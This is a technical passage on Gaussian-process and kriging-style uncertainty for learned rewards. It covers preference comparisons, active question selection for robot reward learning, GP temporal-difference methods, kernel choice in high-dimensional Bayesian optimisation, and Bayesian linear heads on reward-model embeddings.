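Ordinary kriging uses the same expression, with noise added to K, for the variance of an estimated mean. For two responses with a prior correlation of 0.9, the expression equals 0.95, so each reward would look almost as uncertain as before any data arrived, even though their order was certain. For a hundred unrelated responses it equals only 0.01, but that is because the model assumes the average reward is zero, not because of the annotators' comparisons. Treating the average as unknown would add its prior variance to the variance of every reward.

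Language-model preference data usually leave far more than one constant undetermined. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, adding any function of the prompt to the reward changes none of the preference probabilities, so each prompt has its own undetermined level. The kernel may link the levels of similar prompts, but this link is again an assumption. Shen and colleagues let annotators compare responses to different prompts and found that this made labelling considerably more efficient. The level doesn't affect best-of-N, because all the candidates answer the same prompt, but it does affect a rule that sends every response scoring below some threshold to a human judge.

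### The variance of a difference

Choosing between two responses calls for the variance of f(a) − f(b). The rule for the variance of a sum gives

Var[f(a) − f(b)] = V(a) + V(b) − 2C(a, b)

where V is the predictive variance of each reward and C is their predictive covariance. Any constant that all rewards share adds the same amount to V(a), V(b) and C(a, b), and so it cancels.

Suppose the predicted rewards of two responses, a and b, each have a variance of 1.0, with a covariance of 0.9. Their difference has variance 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. Treating the two rewards as independent would give 2.0. If a's predicted reward is 0.5 higher than b's, the probability that a is better is 0.87 with the correct variance and 0.64 with a variance of 2.0. The covariance takes one extra calculation for each pair, and software that returns only a variance for each response discards it.

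The shared variance from the common level also makes lower confidence bounds less effective. These bounds subtract a multiple of each response's standard deviation from its score. If two candidates have variances of 0.02 and 0.20 without the common level, their standard deviations differ by 0.31. If the common level adds 0.95 to both variances, the standard deviations differ by only 0.09, and the bound hardly penalises the less certain candidate more than the other. Measuring each candidate relative to a fixed reference response to the same prompt avoids this problem.

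Geostatisticians have worked with differences since Matheron, because the variogram is built from them. For a stationary process with prior variance s², the variogram equals s² − k(x, x′), so the prior variance of a difference is twice the variogram. Adding a constant to the whole field leaves the variogram unchanged, so a geologist can compute it without knowing the average grade. Matheron's theory requires only the differences to be stationary, so the variogram can keep rising without reaching a sill, as a straight line does. A single value then has infinite variance, but every difference has finite variance, and kriging still works if the weights sum to one. Comparison data fit this framework well because they contain only information about differences.

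The parallel has two limits. A variogram describes the function before any data are observed and depends only on the separation of the two points, while the predictive variance of a difference also depends on where the comparisons lie. A developer also cannot plot a variogram from comparisons, as a geologist does from boreholes, because annotators report the sign of a difference but not its size. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* recovers some information about the size by letting people state, on a bounded scale, how strongly they prefer one option. It replaces the probit likelihood with one based on the Beta distribution and keeps the Laplace approximation. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who cannot tell close options apart and to choices that serve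 several conflicting goals.

### Learning a robot's reward by asking questions

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to robots. A person watches two trajectories and says which is better. The Gaussian process takes a short vector of features of each trajectory, such as its average speed. The paper uses a probit likelihood with a Laplace approximation to the posterior, and mentions expectation propagation as a more accurate but slower alternative.

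They fix the zero of the scale by choosing an arbitrary reference point r and requiring f(r) = 0. If k is the squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1, the new kernel is

k(a, b) − k(a, r)k(b, r)

which is the covariance of f after one noise-free measurement of zero at r. As Bıyık and colleagues point out, this rules out no set of preferences, since any reward function can be shifted to pass through zero at r. It does change the prior variances. Far from r, the difference f(a) − f(r) now has variance 1, where the original kernel gave 2. Subtracting f(r) from the whole function would leave every difference variance as it was, and would give the kernel k(a, b) − k(a, r) − k(b, r) + k(r, r).

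Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters. Bıyık and colleagues pick the pair with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | f)]

H is the entropy in bits. The first term is large when the model cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would find the question easy, whatever the true reward function is. A question between two equally good options maximises the first term but is a poor choice if the person can only guess. Comparing a trajectory with itself has a gain of exactly zero, though some earlier selection rules could choose that question.

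The information gained from a comparison depends on the variance of the difference between the two trajectories' rewards. Suppose the noise variance σ² is 1 and the model predicts equal rewards. If the two rewards are independent and each has variance 1.0, their difference has variance 2.0 and the comparison yields 0.28 bits. If their covariance is 0.9, the difference has variance 0.2 and the comparison yields 0.04 bits. A rule based only on the individual variances would rate the two comparisons the same.

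Bıyık and colleagues simulated a driving task with four features and a task with two features in which a robot hits a falling capsule into a basket. They ran each experiment five times. A simulated person answered up to 200 questions, with noise, according to a known linear or quadratic reward function. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Chosen questions clearly beat random ones in both tasks, but this result depends on the test set. Most random trajectories are dull, with a car that creeps back and forth or a robot that misses the capsule, so the researchers selected test trajectories that were well spread out in feature space. They warn that with a large test set full of dull trajectories, random questions can look as good as chosen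 ones or better.

They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a variant of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot controlled only the speed and angle of the shot and was not given the targets' locations. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus 5 random questions for testing, and then rated each method's best shot from 1 to 9.

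| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, and the first method's advantage was statistically significant on both measures. The linear model did badly partly because a linear reward always peaks at an extreme speed or angle, so it cannot prefer a target in the middle. The accuracies are rough because there were 50 test answers in total. The study supports using the variance to choose the next question, which only requires ranking the pairs correctly. It did not test whether the variances were the right size.

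The method above assumes few features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies the same selection rule to neural reward models. Zhou and Biyik restrict the network's weights to a 200-dimensional subspace and keep a Gaussian distribution over it. After every answer, they update this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate. In twelve simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, their method matched or beat four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. On the one task where they checked calibration, its predicted probabilities had the smallest calibration error of the five methods. Those are probabilities of answers, so the undetermined constant has already cancelled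 out. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units in the main experiments, and Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a language model.

### Values from step-by-step rewards

The value function calls for a different kind of measurement. Let an agent move from state s to state s′ and receive a reward r. The value of s is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Rearranged, this Bellman equation reads

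r = V(s) − γV(s′) + noise

*Bayes Meets Bellman* (Engel, Mannor and Meir, 2003) introduced Gaussian process temporal-difference learning, which puts a Gaussian process prior on V and treats each reward as a noisy measurement of this combination of two unknowns. This treatment of rewards resembles block kriging, in which a geostatistician predicts the average grade of a panel from point samples. That average is a linear combination of unknown point values, so it is jointly Gaussian with them, and its covariances are averages of the point covariances. In Engel's method, the linear combinations are measured rather than predicted, but the same rule applies.

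Write H for the matrix with one row for each transition, containing 1 in the column of s and −γ in the column of s′. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the variance of the value at a state x is

k(x, x) − k*ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹Hk*

This is the kriging variance with HKHᵀ as the covariance among the measurements and Hk* as their covariance with the target. If γ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary Gaussian process regression on rewards, which is the case for a language model that gives one response and receives one score.

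Consider a single transition with γ = 0.9, independent unit priors for V(s) and V(s′), and a noise variance of 0.1. The measurement has variance 1 + 0.81 + 0.1 = 1.91. Its covariance is 1 with V(s) and −0.9 with V(s′), so the variances become

V(s): 1 − 1/1.91 = 0.48

V(s′): 1 − 0.81/1.91 = 0.58

If the reward was 1, the predicted values are 0.52 for s and −0.47 for s′. The prediction for s′ is negative because a low value of s′ would help explain why the reward was high relative to the value of s. The two values now have a covariance of 0.47. The variance of V(s) − 0.9V(s′) drops from 1.81 to 0.09, so this combination is known well. If the run had ended after s, the value of s′ would be zero by definition, and the same reward would have reduced the variance of V(s) to 0.09.

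As with comparisons, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the level common to all values. Adding a constant c to every value changes each predicted reward by only (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.9 that is a tenth of c, so if the noise is independent, it takes a hundred transitions to learn as much about the level as from one direct measurement of a value. With γ = 0.99 it takes ten thousand. With γ = 1, transitions provide no information about the level until a run ends.

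### Random transitions and correlated noise

The 2003 method treated the noise in successive rewards as independent. This is correct if every action leads to a predictable next state, but otherwise the noise also includes luck in where the agent lands. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, dealt with this by writing the actual return from a state as its value plus a random remainder. The value carries the epistemic uncertainty, and the remainder carries the randomness that would persist even if the agent understood its environment perfectly. The noise in each reward is then the remainder at s minus γ times the remainder at s′. Successive transitions share a remainder, so their noise has a negative correlation. If the remainders are independent with variance σ², then

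Σ = σ²HHᵀ

For runs that reach an end state, the resulting method is equivalent to Gaussian process regression on the discounted returns, but it lets the agent update its estimates after every step.

Engel and colleagues compared the two versions on a line of ten states, where a policy steps right with some probability and left otherwise. After 400 runs, the two were equally accurate when the policy always stepped right. As the steps became more random, the 2003 version settled on wrong values, while the new one stayed consistent.

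The variance is less reliable than the mean. The model assumes that the remainders are independent, but returns from successive states of one run contain the same later rewards. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is clearly wrong in most realistic problems. They defend it by noting that averages of such returns still converge to the right values, but this doesn't justify the variance. If the only random reward in a ten-step run comes at the end and γ is close to 1, all ten returns contain that same reward, but the formula treats them as ten independent samples. The stated variance of their common level is then too small by a factor of about ten.

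To choose actions, an agent needs a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Engel and colleagues estimate these values with a kernel on state–action pairs, which is the product of a kernel for states and a kernel for actions. They used this method to train an agent to navigate a maze in which each step could deviate from its intended direction by up to 30 degrees. After 200 runs, the method had produced maps of the values and their variances while storing only 150 to 160 representative state–action pairs.

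### Data from another policy, and the best action

These methods estimate the values of the policy that produced the data. Developers often have logs from an older policy and want to evaluate a new one. The Bellman equation for the new policy holds only if the new policy also chooses the later actions, so a Gaussian process fitted to the old rewards learns the old policy's values. A larger log shrinks its variance towards zero without removing its error about the new policy's values.

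If transitions are deterministic, the analyst can use Q to evaluate a new policy from an old policy's data. The equation Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′) holds for any first action a, provided that a′ is the action the new policy would take in s′, so the analyst can substitute that action for the one the old policy took. If transitions are random, this substitution makes the correlated noise model wrong, because two successive equations share a remainder only if the second begins with the action a′ used in the first. Geist and Pietquin (2014) report in *Kalman Temporal Differences* that this prevented them from extending their method for random transitions to the values of the optimal policy. Assuming independent noise instead biases the estimates, by an amount that grows with the variance of r + γV(s′) over the possible next states.

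The optimal policy adds a difficulty of its own, since its equation contains the value of the best next action:

r = Q(s, a) − γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) + noise

A maximum is not a linear combination, so the reward and the unknown values are no longer jointly Gaussian. For example, if two actions have independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, the larger of the two has mean 0.56 and a skewed distribution. Geist and Pietquin evaluate the right-hand side at 2p + 1 chosen settings of the p parameters and compute approximate means and covariances from the results. Their method is the same as Engel's when there is no maximum, the values are linear in the features, and the parameters stay fixed.

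A simpler workaround adds the reward to the current estimate of the best next value and treats the total as an ordinary measurement of Q(s, a). This makes the variance far too small. In the one-transition example, treating V(s′) as exactly zero gives V(s) a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.48. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chowdhary, Liu and colleagues, 2014) derives conditions on the kernel parameters that guarantee convergence when a Gaussian process learns Q from a fixed batch of another policy's data, but an estimate can converge and still have the wrong variance. *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić, 2026) drops the linear and Gaussian assumptions and derives updates for the mean and second moment of the values directly from conditional expectations. Its evidence consists of numerical examples.

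### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is presumably trying to maximise it. The Gaussian process version puts the prior on the reward of each state and needs a likelihood for the demonstrated actions. A common choice makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under the candidate reward function. The posterior is again not Gaussian, but an approximation such as Laplace's also works here. Fitting takes more computation than with comparisons, because the analyst must solve for the action values under each candidate reward function before evaluating the likelihood.

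Demonstrations also leave more of the reward undetermined. In a task that never ends, adding γg(s′) − g(s) to the reward of every transition, for any function g of the state, lowers the value of every action in state s by g(s). The demonstrator's choices therefore stay as probable as before, and the reward has a free number for every state instead of one free constant. The posterior variance of a single state's reward can stay close to its prior variance however many demonstrations the analyst collects, even where the demonstrations settle which action is best.

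Bıyık and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring comparisons to demonstrations. People find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints, so their demonstrations may be poor examples of what they want. Even people who can demonstrate a task well may want the robot to do it differently. In research on automated driving that Bıyık and colleagues cite, people preferred a car that drove more timidly than they did. A Gaussian process fitted to their driving would learn the bolder style, and more demonstrations would only reduce its uncertainty about that style.

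## Choosing a kernel when inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions

The preference experiments with simulated robots used two to four features per trajectory, while a language model's embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The kriging formulas are the same for any number of dimensions, but they use the inputs only through the kernel, and most of the common kernels depend only on the distance between two inputs. In high dimensions most of these distances can be nearly equal, and the variance then hardly differs from one input to another.

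### Why distances lose their contrast

The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, the mean of the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions D, but its standard deviation grows only as √D. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the matching result for the distance itself. If the squared difference in one coordinate has mean μ and variance σ², then

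mean distance ≈ √(Dμ)

standard deviation / mean ≈ σ / (2μ√D)

For two uniformly random points in a unit cube, the squared difference along each coordinate has mean μ = 1/6 and variance σ² = 7/180. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between the points therefore has a mean of 167 and a standard deviation of 6.2, about 4% of the mean. In two dimensions, the standard deviation is 84% of the mean.

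A common measure of this effect is the relative contrast, which is the difference between the distances to the farthest and nearest points, divided by the distance to the nearest. With 300,000 random points in the 1,000-dimensional cube, the nearest to a new random point is typically about 11.9 away and the farthest 13.9, so the relative contrast is 0.17. With the same number of points in the unit square, it would be around a thousand.

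The variogram is also less useful in high dimensions. The geologist could read off a length scale because her boreholes were anywhere from a few metres to two kilometres apart. In the 1,000-dimensional cube, 95% of pairs are between 12.4 and 13.4 apart, so the measured variogram is practically a single point. We can't see how the curve rises, which we need to estimate the length scale, or where it starts, which we need to estimate the nugget.

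The cube is an extreme case because its coordinates are independent. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) notes that distances concentrate more slowly when coordinates depend on each other. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) and *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) both point out that real data often lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If the effective dimension were 20, the spread of squared distances would be 26% instead of 4%. Nearest neighbours can also be meaningful when contrast is low. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives cases where the relative contrast goes to zero but a noisy copy of a point still has the right nearest neighbour. A near-duplicate of a training response can therefore be recognisable even when all other distances are about equal.

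### One length scale, one level of variance

When all points are about equally far apart, the length scale determines whether the whole space looks explored or unexplored. The table uses a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1 on the 1,000-dimensional cube. The last column gives the variance at a new random point after 100 exact measurements at other random points.

| Length scale | Correlation at the typical distance | Range for 95% of pairs | Variance at a new point |
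|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻³⁶ | practically zero | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.46 | 0.55 |
| √1000 ≈ 31.6 | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.07 |

With length scale 1, the hundred measurements have no effect on predictions elsewhere. With length scale √1000, they remove 93% of the prior variance across a space they barely sample. An intermediate length scale gives an intermediate variance, but the variance is still almost the same at every random point.

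The variance is still somewhat higher at points that differ systematically from the data. With length scale √1000, it is 0.20 in a corner of the cube, nearly three times its value at a random point. An analyst would notice this difference when comparing the two variances, but both are so far below the prior variance of 1 that either prediction would look reliable on its own.

### How Bayesian optimisation came to work in this regime

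Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose expensive experiments one at a time. After each measurement, the algorithm refits the model and searches for the input that maximises an acquisition function, a score for how useful the next measurement would be. A popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new value would exceed the best so far, counting shortfalls as zero. For years, researchers generally believed that Bayesian optimisation worked only up to about 20 dimensions.

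Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, traced the failures to length scales that were too short. They measured how much a model assumes there is to learn by the information gain

½ log|I + K/σ²|

which is largest when the kernel treats all measured points as unrelated. With the length scale fixed at 0.5, the kernel matrix for 24 dimensions was still indistinguishable from one for unrelated points after 5,000 measurements.

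Their remedy was a prior on the length scales that grows in proportion to √D, as distances between points do. Its most probable value is about 0.2√D, at which two random points in the unit cube have a correlation of 0.14 in any dimension. They tested standard Bayesian optimisation with this prior on five tasks, mostly with 20 repetitions, including reducing a car's mass with 124 design variables and controlling a simulated humanoid with 6,392 parameters. Compared with algorithms designed for high dimensions, the method came first on three tasks and second on the other two.

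Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that part of the difficulty in high dimensions was numerical. A popular software package started every length scale at 0.69, regardless of dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, this makes the kernel matrix equal to the identity matrix to machine precision, even if the length scale changes slightly. The gradient of the likelihood therefore vanishes, and fitting leaves the length scales at their starting values. The acquisition function can be flat for the same reason, which leaves the search at its random starting points.

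Papenmeier and colleagues instead started the length scales at √D/10 and fitted them by maximum likelihood. They also started some searches by changing about 20 coordinates of the best points found so far. On four tasks, this version ranked first, fourth, second and second, while the version with Hvarfner's prior ranked second, first, fourth and first. The old starting value for the length scales did well in 180 dimensions but performed like random search in 888 and 6,392. Papenmeier and colleagues attribute success at around 1,000 dimensions to local search, "not to a well-fit surrogate model".

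Hvarfner and colleagues had already proved why expected improvement can search locally. Suppose the model treats the measured points as unrelated, and the best value so far is b prior standard deviations above the mean. If the next point correlates with at most one measured point, its correlation ρ with the best one satisfies

ρ√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ b

For b = 2, ρ must be at least 0.75. Under a squared exponential kernel, the next measurement is then within 0.76 length scales of the best point, even though the variance is far higher almost everywhere else.

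*BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison. It tests six algorithms and random search on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, using 20 random seeds and 1,000 measurements per run, or 500 for one slow method. Standard Bayesian optimisation with Hvarfner's prior was at or near the top throughout. Removing its local starting points made no difference, and confining the search to a region around the best point brought no improvement. It therefore doesn't need these extra devices for local search, though expected improvement may still keep the search local without them. The ranking depends on the tasks, however, and a different algorithm was clearly best on each of three synthetic functions with 100 dimensions.

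### Linear kernels and the boundary

Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, tried the simplest kernel that still allows a function to vary:

k(x, x′) = b₀ + b₁xᵀx′

A linear kernel makes the function linear in its inputs, which amounts to linear regression with a probability distribution over the weights. The plain version failed on many tasks because a linear model places the next measurement on the boundary of the search region. By a theorem, this always happens when the acquisition function increases with both the predicted mean and the variance.

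The proof is short when there is no intercept. Write the input as x = cz, where z is a direction and c the distance from the centre. With estimated weights β̂, posterior covariance S and noise variance σ²,

mean = c · zᵀβ̂

standard deviation = √(σ² + c² · zᵀSz)

If the mean at x is negative, the opposite point −x has a higher mean and the same variance. If it is positive, scaling x up raises both. Either way, no interior point can be the best. Expected improvement under a linear model is also convex in x, so it always has a maximum at a corner of the cube, which is a stronger result. In the experiments with 124 and 388 dimensions, the plain linear model chose points with nearly every coordinate at its limit.

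A lower confidence bound doesn't always prevent this. Far from the centre, the predicted mean minus κ standard deviations is approximately

c · (zᵀβ̂ − κ√(zᵀSz))

The lower confidence bound of a linear model keeps rising in any direction whose estimated slope is more than κ standard errors above zero. Suppose a linear reward model estimates that each additional hundred words adds 0.5 to the reward, with a standard error of 0.1. With κ = 2, the bound rises by 0.3 for every hundred words, whether the response has two hundred words or twenty thousand. The variance includes uncertainty about the slope but not about whether the relationship stays linear.

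Doumont, Fan and colleagues avoided the boundary by first mapping the inputs onto a sphere. They divided x by length scales proportional to √D to get z, and then applied

P(z) = (2z, |z|² − 1) / (|z|² + 1)

Every P(z) has length 1, so the prediction no longer keeps increasing as z moves outwards. In a one-dimensional example with weights ½ and −1, the prediction is −0.5 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0.5 and 0.5 at x = 1, so the maximum is in the interior.

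With this change, the linear kernel matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, using 1,000 measurements and at least ten random seeds. It beat standard Bayesian optimisation on all nine molecule-design tasks, which had 256 dimensions and a similar number of measurements. Adding polynomial terms up to the fifth degree barely improved the results. A linear kernel also reduces the computation from about N³ operations to ND² for N measurements in D dimensions. With 300,000 measurements and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, it needs about one five-thousandth as many operations.

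*The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (El Karoui, 2010) gives a theoretical reason to expect similar results from linear and smooth nonlinear kernels. When there are about as many input dimensions as observations, and the data follow standard random models, the matrix of a smooth distance-based kernel behaves essentially like that of a linear one. On the cube, for example, the squared exponential with length scale √1000 has a prior variance of 1, made up of 0.920 for a constant, 0.077 for a linear function of the inputs and 0.003 for everything else. At 0.2√1000, the shares are about 0.14, 0.27 and 0.59. Although the nonlinear part is now the largest, its values at different random points are almost uncorrelated, so it acts like a nugget and a thousand scattered measurements provide almost no information about it.

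### Why good optimisation is weak evidence for the variance

These methods find good inputs in thousands of dimensions, but that doesn't show that their variances are sound there, mainly because a Bayesian optimiser measures every point it selects. If the model predicts 3 where the true value is −2, the optimiser wastes one measurement out of a thousand and the model lowers its prediction nearby. Best-of-N with a fixed reward model has no such correction. It returns the response with the predicted 3 and repeats the error whenever a similar response comes up.

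Doumont, Fan and colleagues found that a model's optimisation performance is a poor guide to how well it predicts elsewhere. They trained models on 400 points spread evenly over the search region and tested them on 100 more. The plain and spherical linear models had nearly the same errors on most tasks, although the plain model often failed at optimisation and the spherical one matched the best methods. Their errors were similar because nearly all random points in high dimensions have a scaled length |z| close to 1, where the spherical mapping changes almost nothing. The squared exponential generally predicted better than both. When the models were trained on 400 points from an optimisation run and tested on the next 100, all three had similar errors. Both tests measured the accuracy of the predicted means, not of the variances.

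An optimiser can also succeed using only a small fraction of its measurements. On tasks with about 20,000 measurements, *BO-Arena* fitted the Gaussian process only to the latest 100, optionally adding the best point so far. This was competitive with a far more complex method that approximates a fit to all the data. A variance based on so few measurements can guide the next step, but it overstates the uncertainty in regions that the search explored earlier.

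The overall size of the variances may also be set by convention. Hvarfner and colleagues fixed the prior variance at 1 after standardising the measurements. When they estimated it instead, the search tended to collect highly correlated points that were easy to fit, which drove the estimate down. They describe fixing the variance as a way to calibrate epistemic uncertainty, but it serves to keep the search exploring. Checking whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time requires separate tests on held-out data and on the points an optimiser selects.

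The benchmarks confine the search to a box, and some are easier than their dimensions suggest. Papenmeier and colleagues found that in the best solutions to two popular tasks, only about 31 of 124 inputs and 69 of 180 were dominant. The rest usually belonged at a limit of the box. Response embeddings have no such box, and outside the box the spherical mapping can place distant points close together. Two opposite points of scaled length 1 land on opposite sides of the sphere, but at scaled length 10 both land near the same pole, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.92. With this kernel, measuring one remote point would reduce the predicted uncertainty at remote points in every direction.

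### Kernels that assume fewer dimensions

Another approach is to assume that the function is simpler than its number of inputs suggests. This means treating certain changes in the input as harmless and leaving them out of the variance. If the assumption is wrong, the variance is too small where an optimiser could exploit the error.

Giving every input its own length scale is the mildest version. The squared distance in the kernel becomes

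r² = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²

so an input with a very long ℓᵢ has almost no effect. This helps if relevance follows the coordinate axes and the data can reveal which inputs matter. A prior that expects most inputs to be irrelevant strengthens the assumption. In Hvarfner and colleagues' tests on synthetic functions with only four or six relevant inputs, a method with such a prior did best on average.

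Giving each input its own length scale adds one parameter per input. In Muré's simulations, estimating just three length scales made the prediction intervals too narrow. Papenmeier and colleagues fitted functions of 50 variables with a true length scale of 1. When they used a prior that favoured one third, the estimates were still at one third after 1,000 measurements. When this happens, the variance mostly reflects the analyst's choice of prior.

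An input that never varies in the data is a worse problem. The differences between its values are all zero, so its length scale cancels out of the kernel matrix and the likelihood is exactly flat in that length scale. For instance, if every response in a preference dataset is in English, the data cannot determine how far to trust the reward model on a feature that changes only in other languages. Whether a French response counts as an extrapolation then depends on the prior or starting value of that feature's length scale.

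Additive kernels assume that the function is a sum of parts, each depending on a few inputs:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The kernel is the corresponding sum of small kernels. This greatly reduces the data needed, because the model can learn each part separately, but it rules out interactions between parts. Suppose a reward depends on whether an answer is right and whether it sounds confident, and exact ratings are available for three of the four combinations:

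| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 6 | 3 |
| Confident | 8 | not rated |

In an additive model, confidence adds 2 points, so the predicted rating for a confident wrong answer is 5. The variance of this prediction is zero because, under the model, the other three ratings determine the fourth. Raters might well give such an answer a 1, since confidence makes a mistake worse. An optimiser that combines features that scored well separately would encounter this kind of error, and the variance would not reveal it.

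Subspace methods assume that f(x) = g(Ax), where the matrix A reduces the D inputs to a few combinations. Distances between points differ more in relative terms in the smaller space, and kriging works there much as it does with geographic data. Changes to x that leave Ax the same don't affect the prediction or the variance, which is harmless if they don't affect f either. A common way to choose A is to keep the directions in which the training data vary most. This is risky for a reward model, because an optimiser may move responses in directions that hardly varied in training. A developer can separately record how far each response lies from the subspace, since the kriging variance doesn't include that distance.

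## Kriging on a reward model's internal features

A reward model's final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features in the embedding. A developer can keep the embedding fixed and give the final layer's weights a probability distribution, which turns the layer into a Bayesian linear head. The standard deviation of this head's predicted reward is a kriging standard deviation, and it takes little enough computation that a developer can calculate it for every candidate in best-of-N.

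### The linear head as a Gaussian process

Write z for the embedding of a prompt and response, and θ for the weights, so that the reward is θᵀz. Give the weights independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The covariance between the rewards of two responses is then

Cov(θᵀz, θᵀz′) = zᵀz′/λ

Any finite set of rewards is jointly Gaussian, because each reward is a weighted sum of the same Gaussian variables. The head is therefore a Gaussian process with mean zero and a linear kernel.

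Suppose first that the data are n numerical ratings with noise variance σ², and let the rows of the matrix Z be their embeddings. By Bayes' rule, the weights have posterior covariance H⁻¹, where

H = ZᵀZ/σ² + λI

and the reward of a new response has variance zᵀH⁻¹z. Kriging starts from the n × n kernel matrix ZZᵀ/λ instead. A standard result, the Woodbury identity, connects the two:

H⁻¹ = I/λ − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ/λ + σ²I)⁻¹Z/λ²

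Multiplying both sides by zᵀ on the left and z on the right turns one side into zᵀH⁻¹z and the other into the kriging variance. For example, with a single feature, λ = σ² = 1 and one rating at z = 2, H is 1 + 4 = 5, so the variance at z = 3 is 9/5 = 1.8. The kriging formula also gives 9 − 6²/5 = 1.8.

*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this equivalence to the steps of a language model's reasoning. It models each step's reward as a linear function of the step's embedding and derives the predictive variance, describing the model as a Gaussian process.

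### Building H from comparisons

A comparison provides information about θᵀδ, where δ = z⁺ − z⁻ is the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Laplace approximation gives

H = Σ σ′(Δ) δδᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons, and Δ = θᵀδ is the fitted reward difference. The slope of the logistic function, σ′(Δ), is the same weight w = p(1 − p) as in the Laplace approximation for comparisons. It peaks at 0.25 when the model rates the two responses equally and falls to 0.018 at a difference of 4. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the approximation to a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, after ordinary training.

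The λ in H has to be on the same scale as the one used in training. Training code usually averages the loss over the n comparisons, and adding (λ/2)|θ|² to an averaged loss implies a prior precision of nλ, not λ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates for reward models, writes the loss as an average and H as a sum, with the same λ in both. With 60,000 comparisons, this mismatch would make the standard deviation about 245 times too large in directions without data.

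Each comparison adds information only along the direction in which its two responses differ. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, give an example where this matters. Every prompt has two responses, and δ is (1, 0) for all prompts except one, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α(½, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 for every prompt. A developer who samples a few prompts at random will probably miss the exception. If the length of the weights is limited to α, the fitted weights are then (α, 0), and the model scores the wrong response to the missed prompt higher by α/2.

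This error can be detected from the variance. Comparisons along the first feature leave the second diagonal entry of H at λ, so the variance of the odd prompt's reward difference never falls below three-quarters of its prior value. Das and colleagues choose the pair with the largest √(δᵀH⁻¹δ) for the next comparison. After one comparison on an ordinary prompt, this rule selects the odd prompt's pair.

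### Two shortcuts

The weights σ′(Δ) depend on the fitted reward, so the whole sum must be recomputed each time θ changes. *RewardUQ* therefore drops the weights and attributes the same choice to Das and colleagues, although their theory keeps them. Without weights, each new comparison adds one δδᵀ term to H.

Since the weights never exceed 0.25, dropping them makes the contribution of the data at least four times too large. In well-sampled directions, the standard deviation is then at most half what it should be. The size of the error varies, so a constant multiplier can't correct it. For example, if annotators compared good answers with gibberish and the fitted differences were about 4, the standard deviation along the direction separating the two would be 7.5 times too small. A developer who fits the head only once has little reason to drop the weights, because computing them takes a single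 pass through the data.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, take a different shortcut and add up the single embeddings of all the responses:

M = Σ (z⁺z⁺ᵀ + z⁻z⁻ᵀ) + λI

With m for the midpoint of the two embeddings, each term equals ½δδᵀ + 2mmᵀ. The second part treats whatever the two responses have in common as if annotators had rated it. Suppose the first feature measures politeness, and each of 100 pairs consists of a response at (5, 0.5) and one at (5, −0.5). The responses are equally polite, so the comparisons contain no information about whether annotators value politeness. With λ = 1 and evenly matched responses, the three matrices give:

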